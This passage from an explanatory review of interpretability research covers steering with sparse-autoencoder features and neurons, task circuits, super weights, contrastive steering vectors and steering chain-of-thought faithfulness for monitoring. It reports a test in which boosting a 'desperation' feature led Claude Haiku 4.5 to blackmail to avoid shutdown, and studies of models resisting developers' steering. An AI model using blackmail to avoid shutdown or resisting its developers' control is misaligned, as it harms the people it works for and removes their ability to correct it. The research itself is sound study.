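| Gender bias awareness | gender bias +10% | age bias +13% |
| Anti-abortion views | anti-abortion answers +50% | anti-immigration answers +21.6% |
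| Immigrants taking jobs | anti-immigration answers +3.9% | not given |

The anti-abortion feature moved opinions on immigration over five times as far as the immigration feature did, although it doesn't appear to be active on text about immigration. The gender feature affected age bias more than gender bias, and it increased gender bias even though its label includes the word "awareness". Anthropic suggests that the steered model may have overemphasised gender, and points out that the automatic labels give a feature's topic but not whether the feature pushes for or against anything.

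Two features reduced bias, roughly as a developer would want. "Multiple perspectives" at a factor of 5 lowered the overall bias score by about 3% and age bias by 17%, with no loss of accuracy on BBQ. "Neutrality and impartiality" lowered bias in all nine categories, with some loss of accuracy.

Prompts had side effects too. Durmus and colleagues told the model in a prompt what to think about abortion and then asked it about immigration. It chose anti-immigration answers 16% of the time when told to be generally in favour of abortion rights and 51% of the time when told to be generally against abortion. Some of the spillover between the two topics may therefore come from how the model associates political opinions rather than from imprecise features. That wouldn't obviously explain the effect of a gender feature on age bias. Anthropic reported no comparison with random directions of equal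 length, so part of that effect may also have little to do with gender.

### Why a label can fail to predict an effect

A feature's label depends on eᵢ, which determines when the feature is active. Steering adds dᵢ, and its effect depends on what later layers compute from it. Training optimises eᵢ and dᵢ together to reconstruct h, but doesn't constrain how dᵢ affects later layers. A feature could be active on every discussion of gender bias and still mainly affect, say, tone.

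*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes input features, whose activations match a recognisable pattern in the text, from output features, which have a recognisable effect on what the model writes. It identifies output features by listing the tokens that score highest when a feature's direction is multiplied directly by the model's output matrix, then intervening on the feature and checking whether those tokens become more probable. The check requires a single run of the model and no examples of the concept. Few features scored highly as both input and output features. Features in earlier layers mostly detected patterns in the input, while those in later layers were more likely to drive the output.

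Even the tokens a feature favours don't always predict what suppressing it will do. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that looked almost the same. Both were active on the word "green", in similar texts and layers, and both favoured tokens for green. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that reproduces what MLP blocks compute. Suppressing one feature changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other did nothing.

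The two features had different effects because they connect to different later features. The first connects to features for hexadecimal colour codes, while the second connects to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". Goel and colleagues therefore asked for the hex value of green instead, and suppressing the first feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. An experimenter who had used only the question about grass would have concluded that the first feature had no effect.

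They then assembled ten groups of three to five lookalike features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, ranked the candidates. A score of 0 means it always put the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it favours | 0.446 |
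| Those texts and the later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the standard descriptions, the ranking was barely better than chance. Goel and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by picking groups of features with similar standard descriptions, and they present the results as preliminary. But an auditor can also have to choose between similarly described features. In one of the study's examples, several features related to "desperation" were candidates for making Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test scenario where it is about to be shut down. Turning up one of them produced blackmail, while turning up the others had no effect. The effective feature's connections suggested acting on desperation, whereas the others connected to features for talking about it.

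### AxBench and the replies

Even when an SAE feature can steer a model, prompting may work better. AxBench, a benchmark introduced in 2025, compares the two, along with finetuning and simpler steering vectors. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. Each method must make a model include a given concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. The concepts are short descriptions of SAE features, each from one of Google's Gemma-2 models. Five instructions are used to choose the steering strength, and five others to measure the result. Another language model grades each answer from 0 to 2 on presence of the concept, adherence to the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three grades.

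The harmonic mean gives a lower score when the grades are uneven. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a 0 on any of the three makes the total 0. A model that answers perfectly but never mentions the concept therefore scores 0, as does one that talks only about the concept. Golden Gate Claude would score poorly on the responses where it fixated most on the bridge.

In the original results, prompting beat every other method and finetuning came second. SAE features did worse than simple baselines, such as the difference between average activations on texts with and without the concept. This counted against SAEs because computing that difference requires only a few labelled examples, while training an SAE takes a lot of computation.

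The benchmark may understate how well SAEs can steer, though. If the concept is the feature's label and the label comes from what activates the feature, a low score may mean that the label doesn't describe the feature's effect on the output. Steering with an input feature would fail even if the dictionary contained a good output feature for the same concept. Two replies support this reading. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* reports that discarding features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective, which brought SAEs close to supervised methods. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled data to select and relabel features. Those features performed nearly as well as LoRA, the benchmark's reference form of finetuning, which trains a small set of added weights.

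The replies convince me that AxBench's first results understated what SAE features can do, but two limits remain. One attraction of SAEs was that nobody had to supply examples of the concept, and Jørgensen and Hansen's pipeline needs them. Even when SAE features match LoRA, they still rank below prompting in AxBench's original results. Features may still be worth using where a prompt isn't reliable enough, such as when a user could persuade the model to ignore its instructions, but AxBench doesn't test such cases.

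### Steering with neurons instead

If choosing the right feature matters so much, the sparse-autoencoder dictionary may matter less than it seemed. Shone and Dunlap steered with MLP neurons instead, and these worked about as well as trained vectors. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, with no training and no labelled examples. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A neuron can evidently be good for steering without being an especially good detector, which fits the distinction between input and output features.

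Ernst and colleagues went further and looked for small sets of units to push together. Their "neurons" are not MLP neurons but single numbers in the outputs of attention heads, before the model adds those outputs to the residual stream. Their method, Distributed Sparse Interventions (DSI), starts from prompts with ten worked examples of a task and prompts with none. For each unit it computes

a′ = average activation with examples − average activation without

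and multiplies a′ by a gradient to estimate how much adding it would help the right answer. It keeps the n units with the highest estimates. An optimiser then adjusts which units to use and how far to push each, recomputing the effects as it goes and never using more than n.

That last step matters because the first estimate is unreliable. Ernst and colleagues pushed units from the 16 highest-ranked for English-to-French translation one at a time, and some made the right answer less likely. The effects were also not proportional to the strength of the push, and the best strength for one unit depended on the strength of another. Rankings can also miss units that matter, as with Liu's arithmetic neuron, which a gradient ranked last.

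Ernst and colleagues tested the method on 12 tasks in three models. Six tasks require an answer that isn't in the prompt, such as a country's capital, and six require picking something out of the prompt, such as the fruit in a list of words. The table shows average accuracy without worked examples. A function vector is a single steering vector built from the outputs of several attention heads, added here at the best layer for each task. They could not apply function vectors to Gemma.

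| Model and type of task | No intervention | Function vector | 64 units, first estimate only | 64 units, DSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B), answer not in prompt | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3 (8B), answer not in prompt | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 (4B), answer not in prompt | 0.01 | – | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B), answer in prompt | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 (8B), answer in prompt | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
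| Gemma 3 (4B), answer in prompt | 0.12 | – | 0.74 | 0.96 |

Sixty-four units are fewer than 0.1% of the total, and on many tasks between 4 and 32 were enough. Accuracy often matched that of a prompt with ten worked examples. This is strong evidence of sufficiency, since the test questions were new and the effect appeared in three model families. However, the evaluation scored only the first token of each answer, and the 12-task results cover only accuracy on the target task, so they don't show what else the 64 units change. The optimiser could also choose any units at any strength, much as the fact editors could write "Paris" into nearly any layer, so its success doesn't establish that the model uses these units when it does the task unaided. With 64 or more units, Ernst and colleagues still got good results when they confined the intervention to one layer, so the set is clearly not unique.

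They also tested DSI on AxBench, using 500 concepts for each of two Gemma-2 models. When DSI used as many units as the residual stream has dimensions, it did about as well as recent steering methods. The score held up with roughly half that many units in the smaller model and a third in the larger, but declined with fewer.

The sets of units were only partly specific to their concepts. Among 150 concepts that DSI steered well in the larger model with 256 units each, similar concepts tended to have similar sets. But 81 units appeared in more than 80% of the sets, so on average at least a quarter of each set was shared by concepts as different as points of grammar and personal struggles. Those units probably help to get any concept into the text, so pushing them alone would be a poor way to control a particular one.

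### Models that correct themselves while steered

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found that models sometimes resist steering, contrary to an assumption behind all these methods. They asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate probability while adding an SAE feature for body positions at every token. The model began with standing, sitting and lying. Then, with the steering still on, it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sound explanation of probability, with a stray reference to Snell's law in optics.

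The experiment covered 38 such requests, five models and randomly chosen features unrelated to the request. McKenzie and colleagues set each feature's strength so that first attempts averaged 30 points out of 100, as graded by a language model. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of answers and improved in about half of those, so it recovered in 3.8% of answers overall. The four smaller models recovered in under 1%. Without steering, none of the 7,892 answers contained a restart. Steering vectors made without an SAE gave a similar recovery rate, 3.6%. The count includes only explicit restarts, so it would miss a model that drifted back to the subject without comment.

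Reading its own off-topic text is enough to make the model restart, without detecting the interference inside itself, and steering hinders this self-correction. When McKenzie and colleagues pasted the off-topic openings into an *unsteered* copy of the model, it corrected itself more often (7% to 13.5% of the time, against 2% to 3% in the matched steered runs) and succeeded in about 95% of those corrections.

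It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after a correction. When the steered model started its answer from scratch, its text scored 8.7 for relevance. The score was 30.4 after an on-topic opening of matching length and 54.5 after real corrections. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic text accounts for roughly half of the recovery. I suspect they overestimate the rest, because they took the real corrections from answers that had already improved but did not select the comparison texts in this way.

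A search for features behind the restarts found 26 candidates. Setting these to zero cut restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of answers, while zeroing matched random features did not reduce recoveries. The 26 features therefore contribute to restarts, but about three-quarters of the restarts remained when they were zeroed.

For anyone who relies on steering, how easily the rate rises matters more than the rate itself. When Llama-3.3-70B was instructed to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. Finetuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts, but they succeeded no more often than before. An instruction that helps a model resist an attacker's steering could also help it resist a developer's. McKenzie and colleagues did not test steering towards honesty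 or away from harmful content, where such resistance would matter most.

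## Circuits for six tasks: whether the damage is specific

The sets of units that Ernst and colleagues found for different concepts partly overlapped. Circuits, the subsets of components that researchers claim carry out one task, can overlap much more. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks and found that ablating another task's circuit often damaged performance on a task as much as ablating its own circuit.

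The tasks were two-digit addition, evaluating Boolean expressions such as "true and (false or true)", the name-completion task that Wang and colleagues had traced in GPT-2 small, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and easy and hard science questions (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge). The five models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and had 2 to 4 billion parameters.

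### From single examples to a task circuit

Li and Subramani ran the analysis at two levels of detail. At the component level, the units are attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and each model has between 234 and 1,188 of them. At the neuron level, the units are single MLP neurons, and each model has between about 229,000 and 350,000 of them.

For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they wrote a corrupted prompt with a different answer and estimated how much each unit matters:

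score = change in activation between the two prompts × gradient of the right answer's log-probability

They calculated the gradient in two ways. EAP-IG averages it over five points on the path between the two prompts. RelP calculates it once, in a linearised copy of the model like the one Arora and colleagues used.

The highest-scoring 10% of units form that example's circuit, Cᵢ. The task circuit S contains every unit that appears in at least half of the 1,000 example circuits. To measure how consistent the circuits are, Li and Subramani compute

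reuse = average over examples of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

which is the share of an example's circuit that the task circuit covers. Suppose three examples have the circuits {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} and {a, e, f}. Units a and b appear in at least half of them, so S = {a, b}, and reuse is (2/3 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3, or 56%. When reuse is low, the task circuit leaves out most of the units that scored highly on any particular example.

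### Measuring necessity and specificity

Removing a large set of units usually does some harm, whatever the units do. Li and Subramani therefore compare each task circuit with a capacity-matched control, a random set of units from outside the circuit with the same number of heads and MLP blocks. Their measure is

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without S) / accuracy of the intact model

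If a model scores 90% intact, 80% without the control set and 35% without the circuit, necessity is (80 − 35)/90 = 0.5.

The specificity gap compares a task's own circuit with the other tasks' circuits. Write Δ_A(S) for the number of percentage points that accuracy on task A falls when the experimenter sets the units in S to zero. Then

specificity gap for A = Δ_A(S_A) − average of Δ_A(S_B) over the other tasks B

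A gap near zero means that task A suffers about as much from losing another task's circuit as from losing its own.

With two tasks and two circuits, a double dissociation would give a large gap for each task. The table shows invented results for addition and name completion.

| Pattern | Remove the addition circuit | Remove the name circuit | Gap for addition | Gap for names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
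| Double dissociation | addition −60, names −5 | addition −5, names −50 | 55 | 45 |
| Single dissociation | addition −60, names −5 | addition −55, names −50 | 5 | 45 |
| No dissociation | addition −60, names −52 | addition −58, names −50 | 2 | −2 |

In the middle row, removing the name circuit hurts addition more than it hurts names, even though the average gap of 25 points looks respectable. An average over tasks can hide a circuit that isn't specific at all, so the gap has to be large for each task separately.

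### Consistent or specific, but not both

| Units and attribution method | Median reuse | Average necessity | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Component circuits recur from one example to the next but are hardly specific to their task, while neuron circuits are task-specific but recur little between examples. Replacing activations with their averages instead of zeros did not change this pattern, with gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 for neurons.

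The size of the units partly explains the component result. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and its EAP-IG circuit for addition consists of 24 of them. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 22. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit includes all 28 MLP blocks. A model that has lost nearly all its MLP blocks can't be expected to do well on anything, whichever task's circuit the experimenter removed. But even when Li and Subramani limited circuits to the top 5% of components, most gaps were still close to zero. At 1%, the addition circuit became specific in most models.

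These large circuits also weaken the capacity-matched control. The circuit contains 24 of Gemma's 26 MLP blocks, so no set outside it can have the same mix of attention heads and MLP blocks. The average necessity of 0.56 may therefore partly reflect that losing MLP blocks is worse than losing attention heads.

Neuron circuits come closer to a double dissociation. In Gemma 2 2B they average 2,242 neurons, less than 1% of the total. Removing a task's own circuit eliminated all of the accuracy on addition and between 55% and 72% of the accuracy on the three multiple-choice tasks. Removing another task's circuit eliminated between 26% and 31% of the accuracy on these four tasks. The difference is large, but the intervention is not precise, because it also removes more than a quarter of the accuracy on other tasks.

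Removing the neuron circuit for name completion left accuracy unchanged, and an experiment with sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B suggests why. Zeroing the 256 features that recurred across name-completion examples also left accuracy unchanged, at 100%. But zeroing each example's own top features reduced the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, which divides its probability by at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ from example to example. If so, a task circuit built from what the examples have in common would omit the part that identifies the name.

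Feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits, with an average gap of 28.3% of the intact accuracy against 29.7% for neurons. They were only slightly more consistent, but needed only about a tenth as many units.

### Two methods, two circuits

The attribution methods also select different units for the same task. Li and Subramani measure overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits overlap by 0.23 at the component level and 0.16 at the neuron level. EAP-IG component circuits for two different tasks overlap by 0.56. If each circuit had 100 components, the two methods' circuits would share about 37 and the two tasks' circuits about 72. The choice of method therefore affects a component circuit more than the choice of task does.

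At the neuron level, the circuits found by both methods do well on necessity and specificity, even though they share few neurons. Passing these tests is therefore not enough to identify *the* circuit for a task, much as successful edits in many layers did not reveal where a model stores a fact. All of this evidence comes from fairly small models and tasks with short answers. Li and Subramani leave open whether larger models have circuits that are both consistent and specific.

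### Necessary for everything

Suppose an early MLP block converts tokens into a form that every later layer relies on. Setting its output to zero stops the model from adding, and zeroing a random component doesn't. The block is necessary for addition, but it is also necessary for completing names and answering science questions, so we learn nothing about how the model adds by showing that it needs the block.

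To test whether the task-specific parts of component circuits were any more informative, Li and Subramani split each pair of circuits into shared components and components unique to each circuit, using only components that appeared in every example's circuit. Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. For the other five tasks, removing a task's unique components hurt other tasks at least about as much as the task itself. Removing addition's unique components, however, cut accuracy by 95% on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

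In Llama-3.2-3B, all six task circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and 3 were attention heads. One of the heads, in layer 15, directs 34% of its attention to the digits when the model adds and 47% to the names when it completes a name. It seems to fetch whatever the prompt is about, so a researcher who studied only addition could easily mistake it for a head that handles digits.

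Researchers have also taken overlap between circuits as a sign that tasks share an algorithm. An earlier study found that, in GPT-2 Medium, a task about coloured objects reuses 78% of the attention heads in the name-completion circuit. Li and Subramani point out that the overlap would also appear if every task needed the shared components. Telling the two explanations apart requires tests on unrelated tasks.

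### One weight, or three neurons

In extreme cases, a tiny part of a network is necessary for nearly everything it does. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found one weight, out of billions in Llama-7B, whose removal wrecks the model. This "super weight" is one coordinate of the write direction of neuron 7003 in layer 2. They compared removing it with removing 7,000 other weights, including some larger ones.

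| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven benchmarks | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 5.7 |
| Without the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Without 7,000 other large weights | 69.2% | 6.1 |

The super weight multiplies an activation that is already large, which puts a huge value into one coordinate of the residual stream. That value stays the same size through the later layers, whatever the prompt. Removing the weight shifts probability towards punctuation and words such as "the". After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81%, while the damaged model's most likely next word is "the", at 9%. Restoring the huge value without the weight recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also matter in some other way.

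On ARC Easy, Llama-7B scores 75.3% intact, 39.6% without the super weight and 74.8% without the 7,000 other weights. Li and Subramani's necessity formula therefore gives (74.8 − 39.6)/75.3 = 0.47. This is close to the average for their neuron circuits, even though the control here removed 7,000 weights and the intervention removed only one. Someone who tested only science questions would have seemingly strong evidence that the super weight is specific to science.

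The effect is repeatable. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed the super weights at their published positions in five models, and all five collapsed. In OLMo-1B, perplexity rose from 13 to 47,951. They found no effect in five other models and concluded that the phenomenon isn't universal. But in those models they removed the two largest weights, whereas the original method uses spikes in activation to find super weights. Their own results show that a weight's size is a poor guide to whether it is a super weight, so they may have missed some in these models.

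In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), Qin, Lyu and colleagues provide some evidence that at least one of them has a similar weak point. They added noise to a model's input, ranked units by how much their activations changed, and silenced the top units one after another until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. (Their "neurons" appear to be single numbers in the outputs of a layer's matrices, not MLP hidden units.) Removing the two largest weights from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had left perplexity at 12.2, but silencing 11 of these units raised it from about 12 to 401.

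Across 21 models, the number of units that had to be silenced to destroy the output ranged from 3 to 45. Silencing three raised the perplexity of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct from 10 to about 22,000. Three models with at least 70 billion parameters fell to exactly zero on all seven benchmarks, which included mathematics, programming and factual questions. The collapse was abrupt. Silencing the units individually had little effect, as with components that have backups, but silencing the whole set destroyed the output.

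Critical weights are not necessarily good places to install new behaviour either. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the weights they classed as super weights, between 100 and 8,192 of them, OLMo-1B's accuracy on ARC Easy fell from 61% to about 25%, which is chance level. When they instead trained 4,096 random weights in the same matrices, accuracy rose to 64%, although they ran that control only once.

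### Language-selective units

Qin and colleagues looked for units whose removal does the most damage. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, instead looked for units that respond to language, using a procedure from brain imaging. They gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, and selected the units that responded most strongly to the sentences relative to the non-words. A unit here is one coordinate of the residual stream after one layer.

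They then ablated either these units or an equal number of random ones in ten models, and scored the models on three sets of language tests. In Mistral-7B, removing the top 1% reduced the average score from 76 to 45, while removing random units left it at 75. Asked to continue "The quick brown fox", the damaged model wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". In Gemma-2B, removing just 46 units reduced the score from 70 to 45. The random units were matched to the selected ones only in number, but removing the selected units did more damage in all ten models.

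The random control was especially useful when AlKhamissi and colleagues tried the same approach on reasoning. They selected units that responded more to hard arithmetic than to easy arithmetic, then tested the models on mathematics questions:

| Model | Intact | Selected units removed | Random units removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct | 40.3% | 32.1% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 48.8% | 39.8% | 39.4% |

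Both models lost eight or nine points when the selected units were removed, but the loss depended on the choice of units only in Phi. For units selected using stories about false beliefs, whether the choice mattered also varied between models.

Even for language, the random control shows that these particular units matter, but not that they matter only for language. People with damage to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason, which is half of a double dissociation. AlKhamissi and colleagues say this separation isn't evident in language models, because a model that can't understand its input can't do any task presented in words.

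### Evidence for separate domains

That obstacle may depend on how severe the damage is. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) describes milder damage. The study covered 46 tasks and six models, and used attribution to select the neurons that mattered for each task. Removing neurons selected for one language task reduced performance on *other* language tasks by 20.4%, but on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. The models made errors in grammar and word form, while their reasoning stayed largely intact. Removing neurons selected for physical reasoning led the models to wrong conclusions, expressed in well-formed sentences.

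This is close to a double dissociation, though the contrast between bad grammar and bad reasoning comes from reading the outputs. The result also concerns whole domains, and neurons that matter for language in general may not distinguish one grammatical task from another. It therefore gives less reason to expect a separate circuit for each task.

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, likewise found a division between domains when they compared circuits for linguistic and arithmetic tasks in five models. The similarity between two circuits depended mostly on whether their tasks belonged to the same domain, and much less on whether the tasks used the same vocabulary or similar syntax. Kisako et al. conclude that linguistic and arithmetic circuits may be largely separate. This fits the one exception in Li and Subramani's component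 circuits, since addition was their only purely arithmetic task and the only one whose unique components did most of their damage to their own task.

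## Contrastive steering vectors: variation across prompts and models

An average over prompts can hide the prompts on which a steering vector does the opposite of what it should. In tests on 36 behaviours, vectors that strengthened the behaviour on average had the opposite effect on about a third of the prompts.

### Building a vector by subtraction

The vectors in those tests came from contrastive activation addition (CAA), a method that Rimsky and colleagues published in 2024. It needs pairs of texts, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. Both texts in a pair start with the same prompt x. One continues with an answer that matches the behaviour, y⁺, and the other with an answer that doesn't, y⁻. For honesty, the prompt could be "Is the sky often blue?" and the answers "Yes" and "No". The experimenter runs the model on both texts, records the residual stream a at the answer token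 in one layer, and averages the differences over N pairs:

s = (1/N) Σ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

To steer the model on new prompts, the experimenter multiplies the vector s by a chosen strength λ and adds the result to the residual stream at that layer. This is essentially the simple baseline that outperformed SAE features in the original AxBench results.

Take a stream of only two numbers and three pairs:

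| Pair | With the behaviour | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (2, 4) | (0, 5) | (2, −1) |
| 3 | (5, 2) | (3, 2) | (2, 0) |

The average difference is s = (2, 0). Subtracting cancels what the two texts in a pair share, such as the topic, and averaging cancels what varies from pair to pair, here the second number. With λ = 1, steering turns a stream of (1, 3) into (3, 3).

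Anything else that consistently differs between the two answers stays in the vector. If the honest answer is "Yes" in every pair, s also contains the difference between "Yes" and "No", and adding it may just make the model agree more often. If the honest answer is "No" in half of the pairs, the "Yes"/"No" difference cancels out in the average, but it still adds noise to each individual difference.

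### Prompts that move backwards

According to Braun's *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that CAA's reliability depended heavily on the dataset and the behaviour. They also found that some behaviours hardly responded at all and that vectors did worse when the prompts changed.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined the problem prompt by prompt. They used Llama-2-7B-chat and 36 multiple-choice datasets about an assistant's personality, its political and ethical attitudes and potentially dangerous behaviours. For each prompt they computed the margin between the two answers,

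m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

with and without steering. The effect on that prompt is Δm, the steered margin minus the unsteered one. If Δm is negative, the vector has pushed the model away from the behaviour, and they call the prompt anti-steerable.

Suppose there are nine prompts, and on each the unsteered margin is 0.5, which gives the matching answer a 62% chance against the other one. Steering adds 2 to the margin on six prompts and subtracts 1 on the other three. The average effect is

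(6 × 2 − 3 × 1) / 9 = +1

and the average chance of the matching answer rises to 74%, so the vector appears to work. But on a third of the prompts that chance has fallen from 62% to 38%, and the model now prefers the wrong answer. A stronger push doesn't help. If the effects double with the dose, the chance falls to 18% on those three prompts, and the average slips to 72%.

Braun and colleagues found that steering moved roughly a third of all prompts the wrong way, about the same proportion as Tan and colleagues found. The share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets. These figures include prompts that barely moved, but even a negligible effect is a failure for anyone who wants to control a model's answer to a particular question.

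The kind of prompt used to build the vector made less difference. Braun and colleagues tried seven kinds, some of which included the answer. Others put an instruction or five worked examples before the question, and for these the researchers recorded the stream just before the model answered. All seven kinds had a positive effect on average, and none was clearly best. But vectors built from the same questions with different prompts often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 (almost a right angle) to 0.86. So finding one vector that works doesn't show that it is the only direction for that behaviour.

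Braun and colleagues also found that vectors built from 5 to 30 pairs varied widely depending on which pairs they drew, but vectors built from 200 to 500 pairs were almost identical (cosine above 0.99). A steering result may therefore fail to replicate only because the vector was built from too few pairs. More pairs would not remove the wrong-way effects, though, since those appeared with 250 pairs per vector.

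### Predicting which behaviours will respond

Braun and colleagues looked for an explanation in the training data, using two measures. One is directional agreement, the cosine between the steering vector s and the difference for each training pair. In the table above, the three cosines are 0.89, 0.89 and 1.00, for an average of 0.93. A dataset with the differences (6, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4) also has an average difference of (2, 0), so its steering vector is the same. But its cosines are 1, 0 and 0, for an average of 0.33, because the vector is at right angles to the difference between the two answers in two of the three pairs.

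The other measure is how well the two classes separate along the vector. Braun and colleagues projected every training activation onto the line through the two class averages, and rescaled the line so that these averages were at +1 and −1. The discriminability index,

d′ = distance between the two averages / standard deviation within a class

is larger when the classes overlap less. With a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4, and if the values follow a bell curve, only about 2% of them are on the wrong side of the midpoint. With a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1 and about 31% are on the wrong side.

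Higher agreement and a higher d′ were each associated with a larger average effect and fewer anti-steerable prompts. In the six most steerable datasets, the training differences pointed largely the same way as the vector, whereas in the six least steerable they were scattered, some of them at right angles to it. The more steerable behaviours also had tight, separate clusters. The two measures correlate with each other, so they are not independent evidence.

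Researchers can compute both measures before steering, which makes them a practical check. Liu had no comparable way to predict a neuron's trigger. But the measures were tested as predictors for whole datasets, and they don't identify the prompts on which steering will have the opposite of its intended effect.

Braun's thesis attributes the failures to steering in a straight line when the model represents the behaviours nonlinearly. That may be right, but the differences could also be scattered because a dataset groups several distinct behaviours under one name, each with a good direction of its own, or because the model doesn't represent the behaviour at all. The evidence comes from one 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 choosing between two answers, so it doesn't show how the vectors would affect longer text.

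### Faithful reasoning in three models

In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) tested the same kind of vector on longer text and in three models. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can monitor it for problems, but only if it mentions what influenced the answer. Nguyen and colleagues added a misleading cue to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a wrong option, and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the cue. To build a vector, they took the difference between the model's average activations over reasoning that mentioned the cue and over reasoning that didn't.

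In Gemma-3 12B, steering with the vector for the Stanford cue made the model mention the cue more often, by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on BBH (a set of reasoning tasks) and 6 on GPQA (graduate-level science). In Gemma-3 4B, the change was close to zero on all three. In Qwen-3.5 9B, it was close to zero on MMLU and BBH and slightly positive on GPQA.

The small averages partly conceal larger effects in both directions. Since they ran every question with and without steering, Nguyen and colleagues could count the answers that began to mention the cue and those that stopped. The effect is the first share minus the second. These are the results for GPQA, where they tried four cues:

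| Model | Cue | Began to mention it | Stopped mentioning it | Net effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | Unethical insider tip | 28% | 9% | +18 |
| Gemma-3 12B | Stanford professor | 22% | 16% | +6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | Answer in XML metadata | 19% | 15% | +4 |
| Gemma-3 12B | Hint about the grader | 15% | 15% | +1 |
| Qwen-3.5 9B | Hint about the grader | 16% | 9% | +6 |
| Qwen-3.5 9B | Stanford professor | 15% | 10% | +5 |
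| Qwen-3.5 9B | Answer in XML metadata | 6% | 9% | −2 |
| Qwen-3.5 9B | Unethical insider tip | 11% | 15% | −4 |

With the grader hint as the cue, steering changed whether Gemma-3 12B mentioned it in about 30% of answers, almost equally often in each direction. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this kind of pattern as a sign that steering disturbs the reasoning without directing it. A success rate computed only on answers that had originally left the cue out would miss those that stopped mentioning it. If half of the answers mentioned the cue before steering, a gain in 15% of all answers would make the vector seem to fix 30% of the failures. An earlier study by Occhipinti and colleagues did compute its recovery rate this way and reported losses separately, so its results aren't directly comparable with these. It found recovery of up to 46%, with side effects below 5%.

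The result for Gemma-3 12B on MMLU is much better evidence of control. The share of cue-following answers that did not mention the cue fell from 31% to 5%. The model chose the suggested option about as often as before (35%, up from 32%), so the vector seems to have changed whether it mentioned the cue more than how it chose its answer. However, accuracy fell by 7 points, and a single language model judged all the answers with no human check. Even when the model mentions a cue, the rest of its written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

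### Whether the model or the test made the difference

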